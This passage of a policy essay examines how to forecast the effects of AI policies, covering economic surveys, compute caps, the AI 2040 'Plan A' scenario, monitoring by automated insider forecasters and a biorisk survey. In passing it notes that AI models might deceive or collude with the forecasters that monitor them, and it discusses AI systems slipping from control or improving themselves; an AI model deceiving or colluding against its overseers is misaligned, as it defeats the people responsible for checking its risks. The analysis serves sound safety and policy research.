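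Participants' forecasts also differed greatly depending on whether the interfaces through which software calls a language model were restricted. They put the chance that AI agents would improve themselves by improving the software built around them at 90% without the restriction and 67% with it. Aldred concludes that making the restriction more likely could have a high impact. If the restriction caused the whole 23-point difference, a campaign that raised the chance of the restriction from 7% to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points.

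The restriction's true effect could be larger or smaller than this difference. If governments would act only after seeing agents begin to improve themselves, the worlds with a restriction would already be more dangerous, and the difference would understate the restriction's effect. But a government willing to restrict these interfaces might adopt other controls at the same time, and the difference would then overstate the restriction's effect by including theirs. The workshop could have separated these possibilities by asking for the odds of self-improvement given both the policy and the event that prompted it.

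### The economy if AI progress is rapid

A much larger survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used the pace of AI progress as its condition. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

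Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. The scenarios described only what AI could do, so participants had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it.

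The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. They also forecast the economy in each scenario and overall. Their median forecasts for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over 2025–2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, so the averaging formula gives

0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = about 2.5%

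This matches their median unconditional forecast of 2.5%. Medians don't have to average out this way, but the match shows how a group can think rapid progress would cause large changes and still make an unremarkable unconditional forecast.

The differences are larger by mid-century. The following table gives each group's median forecasts for annual GDP growth in 2045–2049 and for labour force participation in 2050 (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). "AI experts" combines the industry and policy groups.

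| Group | GDP growth, overall | GDP growth, rapid AI progress | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even the AI experts' 5.3% is far below the roughly 30% annual growth that some writers have discussed. The economists mentioned slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. They were also very unsure. Given rapid progress, their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth in 2045–2049 were 1% and 7%.

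Karger and colleagues use these forecasts to estimate how many jobs AI might eliminate. Labor force participation is now about 62%, and the economists expect it to be 55% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. There are about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, so the difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of AI, because worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways. For example, a long investment boom could speed up AI and also create jobs elsewhere, in which case the difference would understate the jobs lost to AI.

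In the same survey, about 84% of the total variance in forecasts of GDP growth up to 2030 came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about what the economy would do within a given scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3%. If this is right, agreeing on a forecast of AI capabilities would do little to settle arguments about economic policy. However, each scenario covers a wide range of abilities, so two economists who both assumed rapid progress may have imagined different AI systems, and some of the 16% could be disagreement about AI.

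The survey's sample and design are also reasons for caution. Only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for this, but reweighting can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who responded. Participants earned an hourly or fixed fee, with prizes for the best written explanations but not for accuracy. The researchers also think the historical data displayed prominently on the survey page may have pulled forecasts towards the past.

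### Asking for the effects of six policies

In another part of the survey, Karger and colleagues described six policies and asked how much each would change GDP growth and labour force participation, compared with having none of the six. Participants had to consider each policy in isolation and ignore the political or other conditions under which it might be adopted.

That instruction matters most for policies that are unlikely to pass. The economists' median chance that the US would introduce a universal basic income by the end of 2026 was below 1%, and some participants thought that rapid AI progress would eventually make one inevitable. Suppose that labour force participation in 2050 will be 55% if AI progress is rapid and 59% otherwise, and that a basic income has no effect on it. Suppose also that rapid progress has a 14% chance, and that Congress has a 50% chance of introducing a basic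 income if progress is rapid but only a 2% chance otherwise. If Congress does introduce one, there is about an 80% chance that progress was rapid. Expected participation is therefore about 56% with a basic income and 59% without one. Forecasts from an ordinary conditional question would make the policy appear to lower participation by about 3 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

The economists were told to ignore the reasons a policy might be adopted. Their median forecast was that a basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% value-added tax, would lower participation in 2030 by 2 points and leave growth unchanged. They expected the largest gain in growth, 0.2 to 0.3 points a year, from a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would spend 0.4% of GDP on AI research and infrastructure. They expected guaranteeing a federal job to anyone who wanted one to raise participation the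 most, by 1 to 2 points. They forecast that retraining displaced workers would raise participation by 0.5 points in general and by 1 point if AI progress was rapid.

The policy closest to a limit on compute was a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users of electricity for AI, with the revenue going to consumers. The economists' median forecast was no effect on either measure by 2030. The survey did not ask whether the tax would slow AI progress or reduce its dangers.

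Effects on two economic measures are also not enough to decide whether to adopt a policy. Just 14% of the economists supported the job guarantee, despite its effect on participation, while 62% supported more generous unemployment insurance, which they expected to change neither measure. Among the general public, 57% supported the job guarantee. The two groups made fairly similar forecasts for the economy, so much of the difference in support probably comes from their values.

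Nobody can score these effect forecasts directly because, as Hickman pointed out, a world in which only the policy changes never occurs. Reciprocal scoring could not show that the forecasts were right either. It is also unclear how well people can follow the instruction. Someone who has just written that a basic income would come only after mass unemployment may find it hard to ignore that when estimating the effects of a basic income.

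### Automated forecasts inside AI companies

Surveys like these take months, and the participants see only what AI companies have made public. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using AI systems inside the companies to make forecasts continuously. Abaluck, an economist at Yale, also worked on the economic survey.

Under his plan, a government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to each leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would estimate the chance of specific dangerous events over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company's current and planned work continued. If the chance rose above a set level, the regulator would step in, most naturally by pausing development. The company could resume once the forecast risk of doing so had stayed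 low for a fixed period.

The aim is to act before anyone has demonstrated a dangerous ability. Many existing proposals call for safeguards once a model passes some test, but Abaluck argues that by then, abilities nobody was measuring may already have become dangerous.

He gives an example of how precise the forecasts should be. The condition is that OpenAI makes a future model, GPT-7, generally available to software developers before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is that access to GPT-7 contributes substantially to a biological incident, anywhere in the world, that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

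Even a condition this precise can be confounded, as in the earlier example of a release that depended on a safety evaluation. OpenAI might be more willing to release GPT-7 without the safeguards if its own tests had found little danger. Access to the company's records would reduce this problem, but only for forecasts made after the tests.

A forecast that assumes planned work will continue corresponds to q₀ in the earlier decision rule, the probability of harm if the regulator does nothing. It can therefore rule out a pause but cannot justify one by itself. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of how each regulation would change the risk are in principle more relevant to decisions, but he thinks they would depend heavily on the regulation's details. He thinks his own forecasts can show that some action is needed, but not which one. A regulator that has prepared only a pause would therefore still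 have to find out whether a pause works.

The forecasts also have to be accurate, and the most important ones would be the hardest to check. If a high forecast led to a pause, its condition would not be met, and nobody would learn whether it was right. Abaluck would instead test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark scores and minor security failures, and require them to do better than outside forecasters. Success on these tests would be reassuring, but a system could predict release dates very well and still misjudge the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

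His own analysis suggests that the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but still less well than superforecasters. No human forecasts were available for the 2025 and 2026 questions, so he compared the models with human forecasts from July 2024, using older models that had answered questions in both periods as the link. He would add regular forecasts by superforecasters until the AI systems catch up.

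Companies might hide information to avoid a pause, and AI models might deceive the forecasters or collude with them. Abaluck suggests audits, heavy penalties and a mix of forecasting models whose identity the companies don't know. He mostly leaves open what level of risk should trigger a pause, but says a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action.

### From forecasts to advice

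The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting has tried to put forecasts into a form officials can use. The organiser of a competition it held complains in a post, *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, that most work on AI policy reads like a review of technical risks. An official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

The centre published forecasts for five AI-related scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and the effect of AI on jobs. Entrants used them to write advice for a named political leader, following a four-page template modelled on the papers that leaders usually receive. They had to set out the main options and recommend one. The centre received 29 entries, including one on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips. Judges with experience in government, defence and AI policy graded the entries.

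The organiser describes policy as a prediction of what the future is likely to be and a prediction of how an intervention would change it. In the competition, the centre's forecasters supplied the first, and the entrants had to work out the second when they compared the options. The judges could assess whether an entrant's reasoning was clear and the recommendation practical, but a high grade is not evidence that the policy would have the promised effect. The organiser planned to take the best entries to the relevant decision-makers, who would be relying on the entrant's own judgement of how much the policy would help.

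## What would limits on compute do to AI progress?

An analyst can use a model to calculate how much a limit on compute would delay AI, instead of asking people to estimate it. The analyst writes equations for how AI ability depends on compute and research, fits them to past data and runs them twice, once with the compute that companies seem likely to buy and once with less. The delay is the gap between the dates on which the two runs reach the same ability. The runs differ only in compute and in whatever the equations make depend on it, so the gap is an effect forecast. Someone answering a survey, by contrast, might imagine a disaster or change of government arriving with the limit. But the model's result is only as good as its equations, which are fitted to data from years when no law capped the leading developers' compute.

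### From compute growth to the time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model of this kind, built to study what would happen if companies could no longer increase their compute as fast as before. The same equations apply if a law causes the slowdown.

In the first equation, the time horizon H depends on the compute used for training, C, multiplied by an efficiency factor, A:

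H = F(A × C)

If better algorithms let a developer get the same result from half the compute, A has doubled. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. Then

growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The second equation describes research. Developers improve A by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives

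growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

This growth rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when λ × growth of E equals β × growth of A. If A grows more slowly than that, the extra experiments speed it up, and if A grows faster, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. In the long run, therefore,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If companies keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting into the earlier equation gives

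growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Their estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so the horizon doubles about 0.89 times for each doubling of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured. Halving the growth rate to one doubling of compute a year would make the horizon double every 13.6 months.

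### How long the delay would be

Suppose AI systems can complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, and a government wants to know when they will do as well on 160-hour tasks, which take a person about a month of full-time work. That tenfold increase in task length requires about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). If task length doubles every four months, the increase takes about 13 months. If a limit on compute halves the growth rate, the doubling time becomes eight months and the same increase takes about 27 months.

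The delay grows with task length. Going from 16 hours to 1,600 takes 6.6 doublings, so the limit would delay 1,600-hour tasks by about 27 months. Starting the limit later shortens the delay. If it takes effect after a year, the horizon will already have reached 128 hours, and 160-hour tasks will arrive only about six weeks later than they would have without the limit.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's forecasts of its own compute spending, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Under the model, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of the 2029 date implied by the past trend, and on week-long tasks about two years later than the trend implies. They would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than the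 trend implies. That delay is longer because AI systems reach 80% after they reach 50%, so more of the required progress would happen while compute is growing slowly.

These delays are conditional on the plans of one company, OpenAI, at one date. Its reported plans have since grown, which would tend to shorten the delays. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing from November 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Those rates are weak evidence of whether growth will slow after 2028.

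The baseline also assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months, but recent growth may be faster. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months, AI systems will complete month-long tasks by the summer of 2027. In that case, a slowdown that began in 2028 would not delay this milestone.

### How much the model can bear

Whitfill and colleagues describe the relation between compute and the horizon as causal, a claim that comes from the equations. The two historical trends can't establish causation by themselves, because both are nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. So is anything else that grew at a steady rate over those years, such as OpenAI's staff, which grew about 1.6-fold a year.

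The researchers therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on time. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are each a family of models that differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% when the researchers adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute.

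The line fits the data well, but the data come from only two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The trend also flattens somewhat for the largest models. When the researchers allowed γ to fall as compute grows, the delay to week-long tasks increased from two years to seven. The estimated delay therefore depends heavily on this flattening, which the researchers regard as weak evidence.

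The most consequential assumption is that compute, rather than labour, limits research. Labour doesn't appear in the second equation, so research in the model moves at the same speed whether ten people or a million AI agents are thinking up experiments. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software at an accelerating rate without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

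In an appendix they add human researchers to the equation. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Under the same formula, the result is very different if AI systems do much of the research. If a limit cut the growth of compute from fourfold a year to twofold, but the effective workforce, counting AI agents, started growing almost sevenfold a year, the horizon would grow as fast as it did before the limit.

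Some forecasters expect growth of about that size, at least in coding. Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers, combined with 1.6-fold growth in staff, imply that coding labour would grow about fivefold in the first year and sevenfold in the second. But research also takes judgement about what to try, and the formula assumes that labour can replace compute without limit. If researchers can't learn more without running more experiments, the extra AI agents will have to wait for chips.

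The effect of a law also depends on which compute it limits. If a government froze the size of training runs but not experiments, training compute (C) would stop growing, while experiment compute (E) could still grow fourfold a year. On the researchers' figures, the horizon would then double about every 14 months. The freeze would therefore slow the horizon's growth only about as much as halving the growth of all research compute, and companies could reduce the slowdown by moving the spare chips to experiments. A threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act counts only the operations used to train a model. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of a company's research compute.

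If a government froze the number of experiments as well, the long-run formula would give no growth. But algorithms would keep improving for some time, at a falling rate, because researchers would still run as many experiments as before. The formula is a good approximation only while compute is growing quickly.

### Which innovations would survive a cap?

Past discoveries are direct evidence of how much compute research needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each technique, Barnett estimated how many operations the experiments in the paper that introduced it had used, and how powerful the hardware was.

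Developing a technique can require powerful hardware but few operations. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design on which current language models are based, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, needed hardware almost 600 times as powerful but hardly any operations, because its inventors only had to show that it worked at scale. A quarter of the techniques used a negligible number of operations. Many of these compute the same mathematical result more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require training a whole model.

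Barnett then asked how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under various caps. They could have developed about half under a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and also about half under a limit of eight H100s, Nvidia chips that companies install by the tens of thousands. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures.

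Losing half of all innovations would still slow progress considerably. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. If the lost techniques mattered as much as the surviving ones, the compute needed would fall by √3, or about 1.7-fold, a year, and a tenfold saving would take just over four years instead of about two. His result is discouraging for advocates of caps because a cap would have to be very severe to have this effect. Under the Whitfill model, such a cap would eventually almost stop algorithmic progress.

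Fixed caps may have more effect in future, because the number of operations used to develop a technique has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median technique in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to develop. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. They would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025. But researchers tend to use the chips they have, so some of the growth could be due to their having more chips. Under a cap, they might find the same techniques with smaller experiments.

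Other gaps in the data point the opposite way. The original papers report successful experiments, so the count leaves out the compute used on ideas that failed. It also leaves out later work showing that a technique still helps in much larger models, and everything companies such as OpenAI and Google have kept secret. Barnett did not study post-training, which now accounts for much of the progress in reasoning.

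### Gains that appear only at large scale

A count of techniques treats them all as equally valuable, an assumption that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives reason to doubt. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and co-authors tested the main innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

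They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating to large models and adding estimates from other studies, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to Transformers. The benefits of many other innovations depended little on scale.

Suppose a new design cuts the compute for a run that would otherwise take 10¹⁹ operations by a factor of 2, and that this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. For a run that would otherwise take 10²⁵ operations, the design would cut compute by a factor of 128. A strict cap on everyone's compute would let researchers discover the design but keep them at scales where it saves little compute.

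The two studies are therefore compatible, since Barnett estimates how much compute it takes to find a technique and Gundlach and co-authors estimate how much the technique helps once found. Barnett lists the Transformer among the discoveries that took little compute. Which result matters more depends partly on whom the cap covers. If one country limits its own researchers while developers elsewhere train large models, those developers can get the full benefit of ideas that someone else tested on eight chips. Under a worldwide cap on large training runs, no one would get that full benefit.

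Scale-dependent gains would also undermine the first equation in the Whitfill model, which assumes that A multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. If the factor grows with compute, slowing compute also reduces the gains from existing algorithms, and the true delay would be longer than the model predicts. The finding that Llama and Qwen have similar slopes doesn't settle this, because both are Transformers and the comparison can't show whether other architectures scale differently.

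To estimate how much a cap would slow progress, researchers could measure how much compute each of Barnett's 36 techniques saves at several model sizes. If most of the total saving comes from techniques that work about equally well in small and large models, his pessimism about caps is justified. Researchers would also need to know whether they can identify the best techniques from small experiments. A laboratory could rank a set of new ideas using small models, then test them all with a thousand times the compute and see how often the ranking holds. If it often fails, researchers under a cap would have plenty of ideas but no good way to choose among them. AI companies probably have much of this evidence already, including records of failures, but they have little reason to publish it.

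Even good measurements of past techniques might not apply to future ones. Most of the gain that Gundlach and co-authors explain comes from a single change that researchers made years ago, and nobody knows whether the next large gain will depend on scale in the same way.

### Simulating the training runs

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model covers the case that Whitfill and colleagues exclude, in which AI systems speed up AI research. It uses human labour, AI labour and compute to calculate how quickly software improves, and then estimates what the resulting AI systems can do. Until August 2026, each software improvement in the model took effect immediately. In practice, a company that discovers a better training method usually has to train a new AI system before it benefits.

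In August the group began simulating the leading company's training runs explicitly. This lowered the model's probability of extremely fast progress after coding is automated. It also made the model more useful for testing policies, because government limits on compute affect both experiments and training. Suppose a company makes six improvements in succession and has to train a new model after each one. If each run takes two months at full compute, training takes a year. With half the compute, each run takes four months and training takes two years, even if AI agents come up with the improvements instantly.

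The August update doesn't estimate how much a limit on compute would delay progress. Anyone estimating that delay should vary the assumptions about research as well as the size of the limit. The group warned in the same update that its compute data were several months old and that a single number for training compute is an increasingly doubtful measure of ability. Its model also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips, and a limit might or might not prevent that speedup.

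### A scenario with an agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends a strategy called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents the plan as plausible enough to aim for, not as a forecast.

The scenario's ten-year delay depends on when the governments decide to go ahead, whereas the delays in the Whitfill model are outputs of equations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the move to superintelligence in 2040 is there "just for narrative flow". If the AI systems advising the governments thought making superintelligence safe would take until 2100, the writer would have the governments wait until then. The scenario therefore describes how a long delay might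 come about, but doesn't estimate how much delay a particular limit would produce.

Plan A doesn't restrict total compute very tightly either. The two countries first locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that the other can inspect. They use this control to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving their own software, while continuing to build chips. They raise a shared ceiling on AI ability until the mid-2030s, then hold it at the level of top human experts while AI systems at that level work on making their successors safe.

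80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, reports that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports a range of 3–15% for individual authors. The two ranges may refer to different things, since "something like it" could include loose imitations.

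Kokotajlo also estimates a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if the plan is adopted. Combined with the figures from 80,000 Hours, this implies a chance of between about 4% and 17% that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

He thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI if companies and countries keep racing. Subtracting 15% from that probability would not isolate the effect of the plan, because the comparison is confounded. Governments in the scenario act after several alarming events, and under unusually capable leaders who might have lowered the risk in other ways, so it isn't obvious whether the difference overstates or understates the plan's effect.

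Friedman also reports that the authors' own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. That is hard to reconcile with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Kokotajlo puts the risk from the present race at 50% or more. If the race after the agreement failed were as dangerous, these failures alone would contribute at least 0.48 × 50%, or 24%. An impaired agreement may often still give some protection, and losing control might not always mean total catastrophe. The estimates may also come from different people. Until the authors explain the gap, the 15% is a rough personal judgement.

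### Testing a plan by writing it out

The AI Futures Project had explained its method in an earlier essay, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Someone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible, detailed story in which it improves the world. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether every government and company is doing what best serves its own interests. If the writer can't produce such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

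The essay applies this to laws that make AI companies liable for harm. Suppose a US company is using a powerful AI system to speed up its own research and suspects that the system has aims of its own, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but the rival will overtake it if it stops. A liability law does little to help at that point, though it might have prevented some risky releases earlier. The group accepts that such a law could still be worthwhile as part of a larger set of policies.

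The method also changed the group's plan. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could replace its best programmers. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they revised an earlier part of the story to include an urgent programme to develop it, which is now one of the policies they recommend. A forecast of the risk given an agreement might never have revealed the problem.

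The essay admits that passing the test is a low bar. It is hard to tell from a scenario which details are likely or which ones matter. Describing a future in detail can also make it seem more probable than it is, since people tend to think events are likely when they can easily imagine them. The group recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points and favouring policies that work in many of them.

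Friedman's main complaint is that a scenario meant to test a policy can't "simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". The group did make an exception to its own rule here. Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario stipulates good decisions by the United States, while other countries act according to their interests. This is a reasonable way to test whether the plan could work with a willing president, but it gives no reason to expect one, so the scenario can't support the 5–20% figure.

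### If the agreement fails

In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the think tank Forethought worries about what would happen if the agreement broke down after several years. The plan holds back software while the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast. By that estimate, a breakdown in 2033 would lead to an explosion 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a breakdown in 2040 to one about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

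The plan would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the other cheats. The United States would build its centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a world war. Forethought doubts that either country would notice a violation quickly enough, or go through with a response that would wreck both economies.

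Forethought leans towards starting the other way round, by halting the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly. It argues that governments can easily allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already have. A commenter below the AI Futures Project's announcement also favours heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and thinks these alone would often gain 15 to 30 years. Both proposals rely on limited compute to keep software progress slow, so they depend on how the dispute over scale-dependent gains is resolved. If researchers can make most improvements on a few chips, the estimate of 15 to 30 years is far too optimistic.

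Whether Plan A would make a breakdown worse depends on the Whitfill model's central assumption. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, a 10,000-fold increase in compute could make one possible. Forethought considers this the most worrying case. If an explosion was already coming and almost certain to end in disaster, speeding it up would add little to the danger.

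### Hidden chips and smaller laboratories

Any limit on compute also has to work against people who try to evade it. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that a government might hide. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project using those chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

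By a rough calculation, a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips needs algorithms about 67 times as efficient to do what the whole stock could do in the same time. If efficiency triples each year, the project reaches that level in just under four years. If a limit slows the improvement to 1.7-fold a year, it takes almost eight. For the gap to last ten years, the efficiency available to the project must improve by no more than about 1.5-fold a year.

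Plan A makes that harder in one respect, because it requires developers to publish their research. Forethought notes that a cheat could quickly gain an advantage by using published algorithms that the agreement had banned as too dangerous. The plan relies on growth in compute for most of its progress, partly so that a secret project would have fewer such algorithms to use.

Smaller laboratories present a similar problem. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another commenter thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so,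 most published algorithms would also be less useful to a secret project than to the large data centres they were designed for.

A contributor to *introduction for and reactions to plan a* doubts that Plan A's pause could last even if everyone complied. With millions of AI systems working at the level of top human experts, the contributor expects somebody to produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. Inspectors can stop a data centre from running a forbidden training run, but under Plan A those AI systems would also spend years studying how to make superintelligence safe. They would struggle to do this without learning a good deal about how to build it, and inspections would help less if the resulting design needed less compute.

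## What would follow from releasing or withholding a model?

A company that releases a dangerous model doesn't add all the harm that people later do with it, because some of them would otherwise have used a different model. To forecast the effect of a release, compare the world in which the company releases the model with the same world in which it doesn't:

effect of release = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

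B₁ and H₁ are the benefit and harm to society if the company releases the model, and B₀ and H₀ are the benefit and harm if it doesn't. H₁ − H₀ is the harm added by the release. Both cases include everything that other developers will release.

Suppose attackers would use an open-weight model to do 10 units of damage a month, and a rival will publish an equally capable model in five months whether or not the first is released. Releasing the first model then adds only five months of damage, or 50 units, because attackers could use the rival's model after that. The benefits are limited in the same way. If researchers would gain 12 units a month, the release adds 60 units of benefit, for a net benefit of 10 units. But suppose defenders could use five months' warning to reduce the damage by one unit a month over the following two years. Withholding the model would then prevent another 24 units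 of damage, so releasing it would mean a net loss of 14 units.

The answer also depends on who is deciding. If five companies are each about to publish similar models, each can correctly forecast that its own release will add almost no harm, since the other four will publish anyway. But a government that can stop all five may be able to prevent nearly all of the harm.

### The 2025 biorisk survey

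*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) is the largest survey on how AI might affect the risk of biological weapons. Its participants, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had gained some ability, and for several combinations of ability and safeguards.

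The median expert's main answers were as follows.

| Condition | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the two safeguards. The first would require the most advanced models to be proprietary, with closed weights, and their developers to protect them against "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders.

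Together, the safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the ability had added, or almost 90%. A company can't use that figure to judge what keeping its own weights closed would achieve, because it measures the combined effect of closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and screening, and the rule on weights would bind every leading developer.

The experts were much less accurate about when AI would gain these abilities. Most thought the abilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. They answered between December and February, according to TIME. By April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top team on the test. AI had probably also met the condition in a second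 scenario, which was strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier, treating the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% as something AI had already caused. Both figures are survey forecasts for 2028, and one depends on a condition that most respondents considered unlikely to be met so soon.

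### Is the fivefold rise an effect?

The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast, so it already allows for some chance that AI gains the ability. The condition was that AI would reach the stated score in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose an expert gave this a 10% chance. By the averaging formula, the risk if AI fell short of the score would have to be

(0.3% − 0.1 × 1.5%) / 0.9 = 0.17%

The baseline is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so those forecasts are further apart than 1.5% and the baseline. A forecaster who holds both a 0.3% baseline and a 1.5% conditional forecast also cannot consistently give the condition more than a 20% chance.

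Part of that gap is probably due to a confounder, the fast general AI progress that such a score would imply. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would be improving much faster than the experts expected, and it would have two more years to improve before the period they were forecasting. Some of the 1.5% may then come from the more capable models of 2027 and 2028.

Suppose the risk in 2028 is 1.5% if a company releases the first model to reach the score, and 1.3% if it withholds that model but progress continues at the same pace and other companies soon release similar ones. Withholding the model then lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, compared with a difference of 1.2 points between the survey's two figures.

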